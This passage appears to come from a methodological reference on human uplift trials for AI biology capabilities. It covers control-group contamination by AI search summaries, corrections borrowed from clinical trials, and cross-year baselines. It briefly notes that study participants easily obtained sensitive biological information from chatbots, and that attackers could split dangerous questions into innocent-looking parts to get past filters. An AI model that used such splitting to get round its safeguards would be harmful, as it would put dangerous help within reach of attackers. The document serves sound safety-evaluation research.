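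Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three-task workflow (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 controls (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

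The control group was so well isolated from AI that leakage is unlikely to explain why the trial detected no uplift. A much better explanation is that there were too few successes. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The study could reliably keep the control group away from AI only during sessions, which totaled 156 hours, less than an eighth of an eight-week period. Participants spent the rest of the time near their own phones. The rules forbade studying at home, but nobody could enforce that. All participants had taken a four-hour course in using language models before being assigned to groups. The temptation to use AI probably grew, since the control group became more convinced between the second and eighth weeks that it would have helped them.

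In the exit survey, 65 controls reported never using an AI tool during the study, 2 reported using one once, and 2 reported using one occasionally, meaning in no more than a quarter of sessions. The other 7 did not answer. The four who reported using AI were 5.8% of those who replied. If all seven who did not answer had also used it, the share would be 14.5% of all 76 controls. Excluding the four did not change any of the conclusions.

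Device and network blocking still works in late 2026, but it takes more upkeep. Chrome and Word now have built-in assistants, so a research team has to switch these off as well as block websites. It can do that reliably only on machines it manages. The team also has to test its search filter whenever Google changes the results page, and AI-written pages still get through.

### An offline collection of pages

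The strictest option is to disconnect the computers from the internet and give participants a saved copy of part of the web, with a simple search tool. Participants then can't reach any live AI, whatever Google does. If the saved pages all date from before chatbots, they will also contain hardly any AI-written text. None of the studies above tried this.

With a saved copy of the web, participants run into missing pages, broken databases and dead links, so the control group does worse than it would have done on the real internet without AI. Video would be a particular problem, because it would be hard to save enough of YouTube in advance, and both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Logging failed clicks would at least let researchers measure how often participants wanted something that wasn't there.

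Choosing the pages also does some of the participants' work for them. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar on their longest task, where they gave the human participants the key scientific paper at the start. It was the only one of the eight sets on which AI did not help. Controls averaged 58% and people with AI 53%, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers suspect that providing the paper left participants with mostly reading to do instead of searching. A collection built around the "right" sources could also hide real uplift, so it should include plenty of irrelevant and mediocre pages. An offline collection suits short tasks with a narrow subject, but recreating the whole web of an earlier year is a much larger project.

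### Monitoring, pay and amnesty

Practitioners in Paskov and colleagues' interviews suggested monitoring the control group for AI use and removing people who break the rules. They also proposed keeping the two groups apart by staggering their schedules or recruiting them from different places. Separate rooms don't fully solve this, because students from the same university can compare notes over lunch, and a control participant may then get a model's advice secondhand.

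Monitoring and surveys can catch different people. Besides AI use, Contractor and Reyes counted students who broke the rules during the test itself, for example by looking something up. Proctors saw 2.9% of the control group do this, and 2.0% admitted to it in a survey. Together the two methods caught 4.9%, the exact sum, so they seem to have identified entirely different students. A study using only one method would have missed around half of the known cases.

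Removing rule-breakers from the control group can bias the result, because the people who turn to AI may be the ones who were struggling most. If so, the remaining controls are better than average, while the AI group still includes its struggling participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore requires researchers to register any such exclusions in advance. Hong and colleagues handled this well by keeping everyone in the main analysis and then checking whether the result changed without the four rule-breakers.

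Pay affects how tempting it is to cheat. A flat hourly wage, as in the Scale AI and SecureBio study, removes most of the motive, but real attackers would care a great deal about succeeding. Paskov and colleagues point out that performance rewards make a study more realistic but also give the control group a reason to cheat. Contractor and Reyes paid partly in lottery tickets for good scores, and they needed two proctors in each room. Active Site paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. For a study that runs unsupervised for weeks, an hourly wage seems safer, even if participants try a little less hard.

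Some of the practitioners recommended an amnesty, a period after the study when participants can admit to using AI without any penalty. It works best if people have already received their final payment. The questions also need to be specific. Active Site asked whether people had ever used "an AI or large-language-model (LLM) tool", and named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot as examples. Somebody who had read Google's AI summaries at home could honestly have answered no. Today the survey should ask separately about:

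- chatbots, on any device
- AI summaries in search results, including ones the participant didn't ask for
- assistants inside a browser, word processor or other program
- advice from someone else who had used AI

For each, it should record how often this happened and during which task, because a single question about spelling matters less than a month of troubleshooting.

A survey can also protect participants' privacy by randomizing some of their answers. Each participant flips a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. A "yes" is then not an admission of AI use, but researchers can still estimate the overall rate because they know that the coin alone will produce a "yes" about half the time. This makes the estimate less precise, and most uplift studies are too small for the method. If 10% of a control group of 76 had used AI, it would estimate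 the share to within about 22 percentage points either way, compared with about 7 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly.

### What developers disclose about their controls

Outsiders often can't check any of this for the trials that AI companies run themselves. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 with a system card, a safety report that includes a controlled trial on acquiring and planning to use biological weapons. According to Zhang and colleagues, the results contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter protections. Paskov and colleagues cite the card as an example of published results that omit key details of the method for safety reasons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) comment in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, that such a trial can be very informative but is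 worth less if third parties can't scrutinise how the company ran it.

The complaint extends beyond Anthropic. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that model cards often leave readers unsure whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or wrote a long plan. Readers who can't find that out are unlikely to learn whether the control group saw AI summaries.

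Safety is a good reason to withhold the task and the answers, but a poor reason to withhold how the company kept AI out of the control group, since a list of blocked websites would not help anybody build a weapon. A company could publish the dates, the country, the search engine and its settings, who owned the devices, and how many AI summaries got through. For sensitive details, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and printing that body's statement in the report. Their standard mainly covers automated tests, but its preliminary guidance on uplift studies mentions that AI in search engines and web pages makes control groups less "clean", and that participants may use AI after hours.

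### The price of a clean control group

A control group strictly blocked from using AI no longer resembles ordinary internet users. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* openly acknowledges this limitation. The study removed Google's AI summaries to separate search clearly from chatbots, although students normally see those summaries when they search.

The control group in Active Site's trial doesn't quite match a novice working before AI either. In 2021 a novice could email an expert or post a question on a forum and wait for a reply. Participants in the trial could do neither, because it was meant to simulate a beginner with no outside help. The ban on human contact applied to both groups, which keeps the comparison fair. But for the group with AI, the model was the only source that could answer follow-up questions, which may make AI look more useful than it would be to someone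 who could also ask people.

A control group blocked from using AI still suits OpenAI's High threshold, which uses a 2021 baseline, but it does not show what a company would prevent by withholding a model today.

A study with three groups could serve both purposes. The first group would have a web without AI, the second would have ordinary search with whatever AI it contains, and the third would have ordinary search plus the model. Comparing the third group with the second gives the effect of the model. Comparing the third with the first gives the effect of all the AI together, which is closer to what a fixed-date baseline requires. Comparing the second with the first would also show what AI search adds on its own.

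The main obstacle to adding a third group is cost. A third group of the same size would have taken Active Site's trial from 153 people to about 230, each needing eight weeks of wages and laboratory space. Even then, on the cell-growing task, where about half of the participants succeeded, comparing two groups of 76 would show what AI search adds only to within about 16 percentage points either way. It would be cheaper to run the third group on a short written task, where many more people can take part, and keep two groups for the laboratory.

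A team that can run only two groups should at least stop calling its control condition "internet only". "Web search with AI blocked" or "Google as it was in March 2026" is clumsier, but readers would know which kind of search the participants had.

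## What leaked AI does to the measured effect

Leakage usually makes the model under test look less useful, because it raises the control group's success rate. Clinical researchers have the same problem, which they call contamination, when patients in a control group get the treatment elsewhere. Some of their corrections also work for uplift studies.

The size of the distortion depends on four numbers:

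- p0, the success rate without any AI
- p1, the success rate with the model under test
- s, the success rate of control participants who get leaked AI, such as search summaries
- c, the share of the control group that gets it

The control group is a mixture of people with and without leaked AI, so its success rate is a weighted average:

control group's success rate = (1 − c) × p0 + c × s

Suppose the success rate is 10% without AI, 18% with leaked AI and 30% in the group given AI, and that half the controls use leaked AI. Among 100 controls, the 50 without AI produce 5 successes and the 50 with leaked AI produce 9, so the control group's success rate is 14%. The measured uplift falls from 20 percentage points to 16, and the ratio of the two groups' success rates falls from 3.0 to 2.1.

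Now suppose the search engine improves, raising s to 25% and c to 80%. The 20 unexposed controls produce 2 successes and the 80 exposed ones produce 20. The control group scores 22%, and the uplift is 8 points, or a ratio of 1.4. The model hasn't changed, but someone who saw only the two ratios might think the developer had made it safer.

Leakage reduces the measured difference by c × (s − p0), which is 4 points with the weaker summaries and 12 with the better ones. A summary that appears on every search but helps nobody would not reduce it at all. To estimate how much summaries distort a study, researchers therefore need to know how much the summaries help as well as how often they appear.

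If controls secretly use the model under test, s equals p1 and the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by 1 − c. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination*, which covers 234 articles on mental health trials, found that typically about one in eight controls received the treatment. At that rate, a true uplift of 20 points would be measured as 17.5 points.

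### The cost in participants

The number of participants a study needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference it has to detect. If the difference falls from 20 points to 16 and the variability of the results stays the same, the study needs (20 ÷ 16)², or about 1.6 times as many participants. If the difference falls to 8 points, it needs 6.25 times as many. The actual increase is slightly larger, because results vary more as the control group's success rate gets closer to 50%.

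| Leaked AI | Control group's success rate | Difference in points | Ratio | People needed per group | Chance of detection with 62 per group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 20 | 3.0 | 62 | 80% |
| Weaker summaries, half of controls | 14% | 16 | 2.1 | 105 | 58% |
| Better summaries, 80% of controls | 22% | 8 | 1.4 | 471 | 17% |

The fifth column gives the sample size needed for an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level. A team that planned for no leakage and recruited 62 people per group would probably fail to detect the effect once the better summaries arrived.

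Recruiting more people restores the chance of detecting an effect, but it doesn't correct the estimate. With the weaker summaries, a study of 10,000 people would produce a very precise estimate of 16 points when the true uplift over no AI is 20. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* makes the same point about clinical trials.

Researchers can still plan for the loss. Dodd, White and Williamson (2017), in *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*, recommend enlarging the sample in advance, using realistic estimates of how many people will depart from their assigned treatment. A team that can't estimate this number can check it partway through and recruit more people if necessary.

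Even modest leakage can noticeably reduce a very small study's chance of detecting an effect. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4 had 8 to 10 people in each group, who spent up to two days writing a plan that outside graders scored. With 10 people per group, a study can reliably detect only a very large gap, of at least about 1.3 standard deviations. If leakage removed a fifth of that gap, the chance of detecting it would fall from 80% to about 60%.

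### Thresholds stated as ratios

Leakage distorts a ratio most when few people succeed without AI. Suppose p0 is 2%, p1 is 22%, s is 10%, and half of the controls are exposed. Leakage again removes 4 points from a 20-point difference, but the ratio falls from 11 to 3.7.

The biology study by Zhang and colleagues also had a low baseline, with about 5% accuracy for controls. If equally good AI had supplied a tenth of the controls' answers, their accuracy without it would have been about 3.7%. The difference between the groups would then be 13 points instead of 12, and the ratio would be 4.6 instead of 3.4.

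Suppose a company must add safeguards if its model at least doubles the success rate. In the main example, the model easily meets that threshold with no leakage, barely meets it with the weaker summaries, and falls well short with the better ones. If the threshold were 2.5 times the baseline rate, the company would not have to add safeguards even with the weaker summaries. If it were an increase of 10 percentage points, safeguards would still be required with the weaker summaries but not with the better ones. Differences are therefore somewhat safer than ratios, and a study should always publish both success rates so that readers can calculate the difference and the ratio.

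### A screening trial whose controls got screened

An American trial of prostate cancer screening shows how badly a control group can be contaminated when its members get the intervention outside the trial. From 1993 to 2001, the PLCO trial assigned 76,693 men to either annual blood tests or usual care. *Prostate-specific antigen-based screening* reports that 40% to 52% of the usual-care group had been tested, and that after 13 years the death rates from prostate cancer did not differ significantly, at 3.7 per 10,000 person-years in the screening group and 3.4 in the usual-care group.

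The problem later turned out to be worse. *Is it time for Canada to revisit its approach to prostate cancer* reports that up to 90% of the control group had at least one test during the study, and that controls reported more testing than the men assigned to screening. *Prostate Cancer Screening in Contemporary Era* reports that models assuming less contamination suggest screening would have cut deaths by 27% to 32%. Those figures depend on the modellers' assumptions, but the original result could not show that screening was useless.

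Men in PLCO's control group could take the test without breaking the trial's rules, because usual care included a test that American doctors were already offering. A control group told to use "the internet" is now in much the same position. Researchers should also log exposure as it happens, because estimates made years later can differ by a factor of two, as they did for PLCO.

### Comparing people as assigned

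The standard analysis, called intention-to-treat, compares participants by the group they were assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. Its advantage is that random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, and participants' later behavior can't change that. Hong and colleagues used it in the Active Site trial, counting people who dropped out as not having finished. It gives a valid estimate of what access to the model added to whatever the controls had, so it does not remove the dilution from leaked AI.

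In most drug trials, dilution is the safer error, because it makes a drug look weaker and regulators are less likely to approve one that doesn't work. In an uplift study, a small effect is the reassuring result and a company may rely on it to release a model, so dilution can make the model look safer than it is. Dodd and colleagues call analysis by assigned group "anticonservative" when researchers want to show that two treatments are equivalent, because departures from the assigned treatment make the groups more alike. *Applying the Estimands Framework to Non-Inferiority Trials* (Morgan et al., 2025) discusses the same concern about trials meant to show that a new treatment is no worse than an old one. A finding of "no significant uplift" should therefore carry little weight unless the study also shows that leakage was low.

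A per-protocol analysis removes the controls who used AI. If those people were struggling, the remaining controls look too good. Dodd and colleagues describe a British trial of honey dressings for wounds in which the bias may have run the other way. Clinical staff outside the trial wanted honey for their patients, especially the younger and fitter ones, whom they expected to heal well. Removing those patients from the control group would have made the remaining controls look too bad, and so made honey look too good.

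The choice of whom to count can greatly change a trial's result. *Multi-marker risk-based screening for prostate cancer* describes a Quebec screening trial in which researchers reported 62% fewer deaths when they compared men by the treatment they received, but no significant effect when they compared men as assigned. The Active Site trial is a milder example, though Hong and colleagues selected people by attendance, not by AI use. When they counted only the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap in the cell-growing task rose from 13.6 to 17.2 points and became statistically significant.

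### The effect on people who complied

Another method estimates the effect on compliers, the people who use AI if the study gives it to them and don't use it otherwise. In conference slides on clinical trials, Goldsmith lists compliers as one of four types of participant. The others are people who would take the treatment whichever group they were in, people who would never take it, and people who would take it only if assigned to the control group. Researchers usually assume that nobody belongs to the last type.

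The calculation divides the measured difference by the gap in AI use between the groups:

effect on compliers = measured difference ÷ (share using AI in the AI group − share using AI in the control group)

Suppose everyone in the AI group uses the model, and a tenth of controls secretly use the same one. With p0 at 10% and p1 at 30%, the control group scores 12% and the measured difference is 18 points. Dividing by 0.9, the difference in the share of each group using the model, gives the correct effect of 20 points. This method, called instrumental variables, doesn't require the controls who used the model to resemble the other participants, because it never compares them directly with those who followed their assignment.

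Correcting for noncompliance can change the estimated effect a lot. Dodd and colleagues describe a trial of vitamin A in Indonesian villages, where a fifth of the children who should have received the vitamin did not. Death rates were about 40% lower in the villages assigned to it, but the estimated reduction among compliers was over 70%. The missed children must have had a much higher death rate than the others, because otherwise the correction would have raised the estimate only from 40% to 50%.

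The method can also reconcile studies with different amounts of contamination. In *Instrumental Variable Methods Reconcile Intention-to-Screen Effects Across Pragmatic Cancer Screening Trials*, Angrist and Hull (2023) compared 17 sites from five trials of bowel cancer screening. The effects of being assigned to screening varied widely across sites, but the estimated effects of actually being screened were very similar. Angrist, Kowalski and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a large trial of menopausal hormone therapy in which many controls had started treatment. They estimated substantially larger risks and benefits than the analyses behind medical guidelines.

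For uplift studies, the method has three main weaknesses:

- Assignment must affect success only through AI use. This fails if controls lose heart because they didn't get the model, or work harder to make up for it.
- The result applies to compliers. Extending it to everyone requires a further assumption, which *The Impact of a Mobile Money–Based Intervention on Maternal and Neonatal Health*, a trial in Madagascar, states openly: people who didn't take up the treatment would have responded as the others did.
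- Leaked AI must be as good as the AI under test.

The last condition fails badly for search summaries. In the main example with the weaker summaries, half of the controls are exposed, so the calculation divides 16 by 0.5 and gives 32 points, while the true uplift is 20. An uplift of 32 would mean that −2% of people succeed without AI, which is impossible. With the better summaries, the calculation gives 40 points, which implies a success rate of −10% without AI.

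A researcher could instead count seeing a summary as a fraction of using the model. The weaker summaries raise the success rate by 8 points and the model raises it by 20, so each exposed control counts as 40% of a model user. The average across the control group is 20%, and dividing the measured 16 points by 0.8 gives the correct 20. But calculating that fraction requires knowing p0, the success rate without AI, which the researcher was trying to find out. A third group without AI would provide p0, but the researcher could then compare the model group with it directly and wouldn't need the correction.

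This division corrects a difference but not a ratio. *Instrumental variable methods for a binary outcome* (2017) discusses methods that produce ratios for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone completes a task.

### Working back from exposure logs

If a study logs who saw AI summaries, a researcher can rearrange the dilution formula to recover the success rate without AI:

p0 = (control group's success rate − c × s) ÷ (1 − c)

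With the weaker summaries, this gives (14 − 9) ÷ 0.5, or 10%. The formula is exact, but it becomes very sensitive to s when most controls are exposed. With the better summaries, estimating s at 26% instead of 25% would lower p0 from 10% to 6% and raise the ratio from 3 to 5. A team would need thousands of participants to measure s that precisely.

Selection is a more serious problem. People who search more see more summaries, and they may differ in other ways, so estimates of p0 and s that simply compare controls who saw summaries with controls who did not may be biased.

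Suppose half the controls are heavy searchers and half are light searchers. Without AI, 16% of the heavy searchers and 4% of the light ones would succeed, or 10% overall. Summaries reach 80% of heavy searchers and 20% of light ones, and raise the success rate by 8 points among those who see them. The control group scores 14%, as before, but only 6.4% of the unexposed controls succeed, because most of them are light searchers. A researcher who took 6.4% as p0 would report an uplift of 23.6 points and a ratio of 4.7, when the true figures are 20 and 3.0.

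If people search heavily because they are stuck, the error reverses. With success rates of 4% for heavy searchers and 16% for light ones, and the other numbers unchanged, 13.6% of unexposed controls succeed. The "corrected" ratio would then be 2.2, hardly better than the uncorrected 2.1.

The Active Site trial provides weak evidence about which is more likely. Among controls, each standard deviation of extra YouTube searching was associated with 1.62 times the odds of success in the cell-growing task, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). But heavy searchers may have been more persistent or more able. In the AI group, people who used the models more were not significantly more successful, so the amount of AI use is a poor guide to how much it helped.

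A team could reduce the bias by measuring how much people search before the study begins, then comparing exposed and unexposed controls with similar search habits. Dodd and colleagues suggest a similar trial period for predicting who will take a drug as prescribed. Matching people on search habits still leaves differences that nobody measured. Paskov and colleagues note that uplift studies produce unusually rich logs, which help with this kind of analysis, but they don't consider the analysis a substitute for a sound design.

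### Worst-case bounds

Bounds require no assumptions about which controls were exposed to AI. In the Active Site trial, 5 of 76 controls completed the full workflow and 4 admitted to using AI. If only those 4 used it, between 1 and 5 of the successes came from controls who did not. Counting the 7 who did not answer, the number exposed could be as high as 11. Hong and colleagues did not publish the bounds in the table, which are this reference's own calculation from the trial's counts.

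| Outcome | Controls treated as exposed | Success rate among the other controls | Success rate in the AI group | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full workflow | 4 | 1.4% to 6.9% (1 to 5 of 72) | 5.2% | −1.7 to +3.8 |
| Full workflow | 11 | 0% to 7.7% (0 to 5 of 65) | 5.2% | −2.5 to +5.2 |
| Growing cells | 4 | 52.8% to 58.3% (38 to 42 of 72) | 68.8% | +10.5 to +16.1 |
| Growing cells | 11 | 47.7% to 64.6% (31 to 42 of 65) | 68.8% | +4.2 to +21.1 |

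For the full workflow, the bounds include both a small harm and a ratio of nearly 4, so the direction and size of the effect remain very uncertain. For growing cells, the AI group stays ahead even in the least favourable case. Bounds are much more informative when an outcome is common, because a few doubtful participants then make up a small part of the total.

The extreme cases are also unlikely. The number of successes among the 72 could be as low as 1 only if all four AI users finished, but only 4 of the 77 people with full access did. If the four had the same chance as that group, the odds against all of them finishing would be about 140,000 to 1. Chance leaves more uncertainty than leakage does. Even if no control had used AI, 5 successes in 76 would be compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 14%.

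These bounds describe the controls who did not use AI, who may differ from the control group as a whole. If all 76 controls had worked without AI, between 1 and 5 would have succeeded, provided AI never caused anyone to fail. If AI did cause failures, the number could be as high as 9, since all four users might have failed because of bad advice.

The compliance correction, again this reference's own calculation, gives a narrower answer for the same trial. Analyzed by assignment, the AI group finished the workflow 1.4 points less often than the controls, with a 95% confidence interval that runs up to +6.9 points. Two people in the AI group left without using the models, so AI use was about 97% in that group, compared with between 5% and 14% among controls. Dividing by the difference in AI use raises the upper limit to between 7.5 and 8.3 points. This probably overcorrects, because the four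 controls known to have used AI did so only occasionally. The corrected estimate is still negative, since dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign.

### When leakage exaggerates uplift

Leaked AI can also make a model look more useful than it is. *Contamination in Observational Research on Child Maltreatment* warns that exposure to several versions of a treatment can bias the direction of a result as well as its size. In the dilution formula, this happens when summaries mislead more people than they help, which makes s lower than p0. If p0 is 10%, s is 6% and half of the controls are exposed, the control group scores 8%. The measured uplift then rises from 20 points to 22, and the ratio from 3.0 to 3.75.

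AI advice sometimes misled people in the Active Site trial. In the molecular cloning task, the models often produced wrong sequences and suggested wrong materials. Participants with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than controls did, but they requested the correct ones at a similar rate. Cloning was the only individual task in which they succeeded less often than controls, and the 2.8-point difference could easily be chance. The trial tested chatbots rather than search summaries, so it shows only that search summaries could plausibly mislead people in the same way.

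The AI group can see the same misleading summaries, which would lower p1 as well. But participants with AI searched the web less than controls in that trial, so bad summaries would probably hurt the controls more. The measured uplift would then be too large, and a company might add safeguards that its model didn't need.

Harmless stand-in tasks create a different error, even for a team that wants to compare its model with today's search engine. Researchers can't ethically ask people to make a weapon, so participants do safe tasks that use similar skills. Google says it holds back AI summaries on dangerous topics, so the control group may get more help from them than an attacker would.

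Suppose the better summaries reach 80% of controls on the harmless task but would reach only 20% of attackers. The study's control group succeeds 22% of the time and the group with the model 30%, so the measured uplift is 8 points. Attackers with the same search engine would succeed 13% of the time. If they succeeded as often with the model as the participants did, their uplift would be 17 points. A current baseline should include search summaries, but here including them makes the measured uplift less than half of the uplift for attackers.

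The filters may not work well. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from chatbots despite the safeguards. An attacker could also split a dangerous question into several innocent-looking ones and receive a summary for each. Google's filter might still be stricter than a chatbot's, because a search engine that withholds a summary can show ordinary links instead. Until someone measures how often the filters block summaries, a study of a harmless task should report its uplift over current search as a range. In the example, the range would be from 8 points, if the filters make no difference, to 20, if they block every summary.

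## Keeping results comparable from year to year

A company whose policy names the tools of 2021 or 2023 as the baseline has to test each new model against a version of the web that no longer exists. Researchers can rebuild the old web for a new control group, reuse the scores of people who worked with it at the time, or link a new study to an old one by including the same condition in both. Linking is usually the best choice because researchers can detect some of the errors it introduces, but they have to plan for it while the old web is still available.

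### Rebuilding the old web

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine holds dated copies of a huge number of web pages, so a participant who knows a page's address can often read it as it stood in June 2023. Participants usually won't know the address, because finding the right page is much of their task. The archive can't show what Google would have returned for a query that month, and nobody outside Google can run its 2023 ranking system. A research team could build a simple search tool over archived pages, but it would probably be worse than Google was in 2023, so the control group would score too low.

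An archive has the same gaps as any offline collection, including missing videos and databases that users can no longer search. It also lacks most paywalled papers, and some sites block archiving.

Limiting an ordinary search engine to pages from before a certain date is much easier, but the engine picks pages by their estimated date and then shows their present text. The owner of a 2022 tutorial may have rewritten it since, perhaps with a chatbot. Pages that have disappeared won't be in the results, and the rest appear in today's ranking order.

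A collection of pages saved at the time avoids most of these problems, but it is too late to make a new one for 2021. A team running a study now can save one for later by keeping every results page and document its participants open. Later participants will ask different questions, so the collection will have gaps. The team can estimate how large these gaps will be by taking the searches from another study of the same task and counting how often the collection contains the page the participant opened.

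The AI in a dated baseline, such as the 2023 models in Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold, is also hard to preserve. Companies retire old models, and the open-weight models from 2023 that anyone can still download were weaker than GPT-4. A model may also change while keeping its name. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model began refusing far more requests while the practitioner's team was designing its study. Practitioners want developers to guarantee fixed versions and give researchers access to them, through secure systems if necessary. They proposed this mainly to keep a model the same throughout one study, but it would also let a team in 2028 use a model from 2023.

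Missing pages make the uplift look too large and newer text included by mistake makes it look too small, but a team can't assume that these errors cancel out.

### Reusing old control-group results

The cheapest option is to recruit people only for the new model and compare them with an earlier study's controls. In the Active Site trial of 2025, 5 of 76 controls (6.6%) completed the full laboratory workflow. If another team in 2027 gave 77 people a new model and the same tasks, and 20 of them (26%) finished, the ratio of the two completion rates would be almost 4. But the old controls' true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 9, even before allowing for chance in the new group. Recruiting more people in 2027 wouldn't narrow that range, because it comes from uncertainty about the 2025 controls.

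Researchers did not randomly assign participants to 2025 or 2027. If the later recruits had studied more biology at school, or if the laboratory had bought better equipment, researchers could wrongly attribute the resulting improvement to the model.

Grading can also drift. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, advises evaluators to use the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders whenever they compare results over time. The guidance covers automated tests of models and leaves out uplift studies, but this rule applies equally to them. For written tasks, a team can keep the old answers and have them regraded, mixed in with the new ones so that graders can't tell which year each came from. Laboratory work is harder to regrade, so the team should at least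 keep photographs and measurements.

A small new control group is a useful but weak check on whether the baseline has changed. If 14 of 100 old controls succeeded and the team recruits 30 new ones, the margin of error on the change would be about 14 percentage points either way, as large as the old success rate. Old control results are most useful for deciding how large a new study should be. They could support a conclusion on their own only if the gap were enormous, such as a rise from 5% to 80%.

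### The constancy assumption in drug trials

Drug companies have a similar problem when an effective treatment already exists. Giving a placebo to people with a life-threatening illness would then be unethical, so a trial compares the new drug with the existing one and relies on older trials to show how much better the existing drug was than a placebo. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains how to do this and when not to.

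One of its examples is reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks. Older trials had shown that an existing drug, streptokinase, cut the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo. To be cautious, the FDA used the lower end of the confidence interval, 2.1 points. It decided that a new drug should lose no more than half of that benefit, so the company had to show that the death rate with reteplase was at most about 1.05 points higher than with streptokinase. The trial showed this, and the FDA approved the drug.

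The argument works only if streptokinase still saved as many lives in the new trial as it had in the old ones. This is the constancy assumption, and a trial without a placebo group can't test it. The FDA gives the example of ACE inhibitors, which reduced deaths among heart failure patients when doctors added them to the standard drugs of the time. Doctors have since added other drugs to standard care, so nobody can be sure that ACE inhibitors still have the same effect. The FDA warns that the design may be unjustified where treatment has changed a lot or the old trials' methods are out of date. *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives* (2025) adds that changes in how doctors diagnose a disease and in the dose they prescribe can also undermine the assumption.

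In an uplift study, the dated web corresponds to the placebo, the ordinary web to the existing drug, and the new model to the new drug. The constancy assumption is harder to defend here than in most of medicine, because a search engine can change overnight, unlike standard care for heart failure.

When companies compare each new drug with the last, every drug can be slightly worse than the one before and still pass, until a useless one passes too. Statisticians call this bio-creep. It resembles risk creep, except that the drugs get worse while the AI models get more capable. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a similar "ratcheting" effect when a company interprets one model's test score by comparing it with another model's.

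*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated chains of 11 trials to see how often bio-creep would happen. The first trial compared a drug with a placebo. Each later trial compared a new drug with an approved one and required the new drug to keep at least half of the benefit. When constancy held, bio-creep was rare. In the worst setting, where most new drugs were weak and the trials were small, 6.0% of the chains approved an ineffective drug. Larger trials cut this to 1.0%.

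They then broke the constancy assumption by reducing the share of patients who responded to this type of drug from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last. In the same setting, 16.3% of the chains now led to approval of an ineffective drug, and larger trials cut this only to 10.2%. A bigger sample reduces chance errors but can't correct an assumption that no longer holds. Chains that went wrong also tended to begin with an unusually high estimate from the placebo trial, so a mistake at the start can affect every later comparison. For uplift studies, this is a good reason to spend money on a large dated-web group in the first year and to compare later models with that starting point as directly as possible.

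### Three groups and a link between years

The three-group design compares a model with both baselines and also lets later researchers link their results to earlier ones. One group uses a dated or AI-free web, another uses the ordinary current web, and the third uses the current web plus the model. In the invented example below, the team saves a copy of the ordinary web in year one and gives it to one of its three groups in year two.

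| What the group has | Success rate in year one | Success rate in year two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The dated web | 10% | Not run |
| The ordinary web of year one | 14% | 14%, on the saved copy |
| The ordinary web of year two | Did not exist | 21% |
| The ordinary web of year two plus the new model | Did not exist | 42% |

Uplift over the current web is 2.0 (42 ÷ 21). To calculate uplift over the fixed-date web, the team multiplies two ratios. In year two, people with the model did 3.0 times as well as people with the year-one web (42 ÷ 14). In year one, people with the year-one web did 1.4 times as well as people with the fixed-date web (14 ÷ 10). The product is an uplift of 4.2. In percentage points, the uplift is 21 over the current web and 32 over the fixed-date web, which is the sum of the two differences, 28 and 4.

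The rise came from both the web and the model. The ordinary web was 1.4 times as helpful as the dated web by year one, and its helpfulness grew by a further factor of 1.5 by year two. The model then doubled the success rate.

Dividing 42 by the old 10% gives the same answer, 4.2, only because the group on the year-one web scored 14% both times. Suppose it had scored 18% in year two, with the other results unchanged, probably because something other than the web had improved, such as the participants. Dividing by the old 10% would still give 4.2, but multiplying the ratios would give an uplift of about 3.3. Adding the differences would give 24 + 4, or 28 points, which implies that 14% would have succeeded on the dated web and that the ratio is 3.0.

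It isn't obvious whether to link results by ratios or by differences. The FDA finds that ratios tend to be steadier when the underlying rate of an outcome varies between groups of patients, but its evidence comes mainly from heart disease. Ratios can also give impossible results when most people succeed, since 1.4 times an 80% success rate would be 112%. A team should choose one method before it sees the results and publish the other as a check.

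For the linked figure to be valid, four things must hold:

- The tasks, time limits and scoring are the same in both years.
- The saved copy helps people as much as the real web of year one did.
- The participants are similar in both years, or any differences between them change every group's success rate in the same proportion.
- Moving from the dated web to the year-one web would still multiply success by 1.4 for the people of year two.

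A matching 14% in both years supports the first three assumptions but doesn't prove them, because gaps in the saved copy might have lowered scores by 4 points while participants' better education raised them by 4. The fourth, the constancy assumption, can be tested directly only by running the dated web again. A team could do this every third year, much as a drug trial can include a placebo group where that is ethical.

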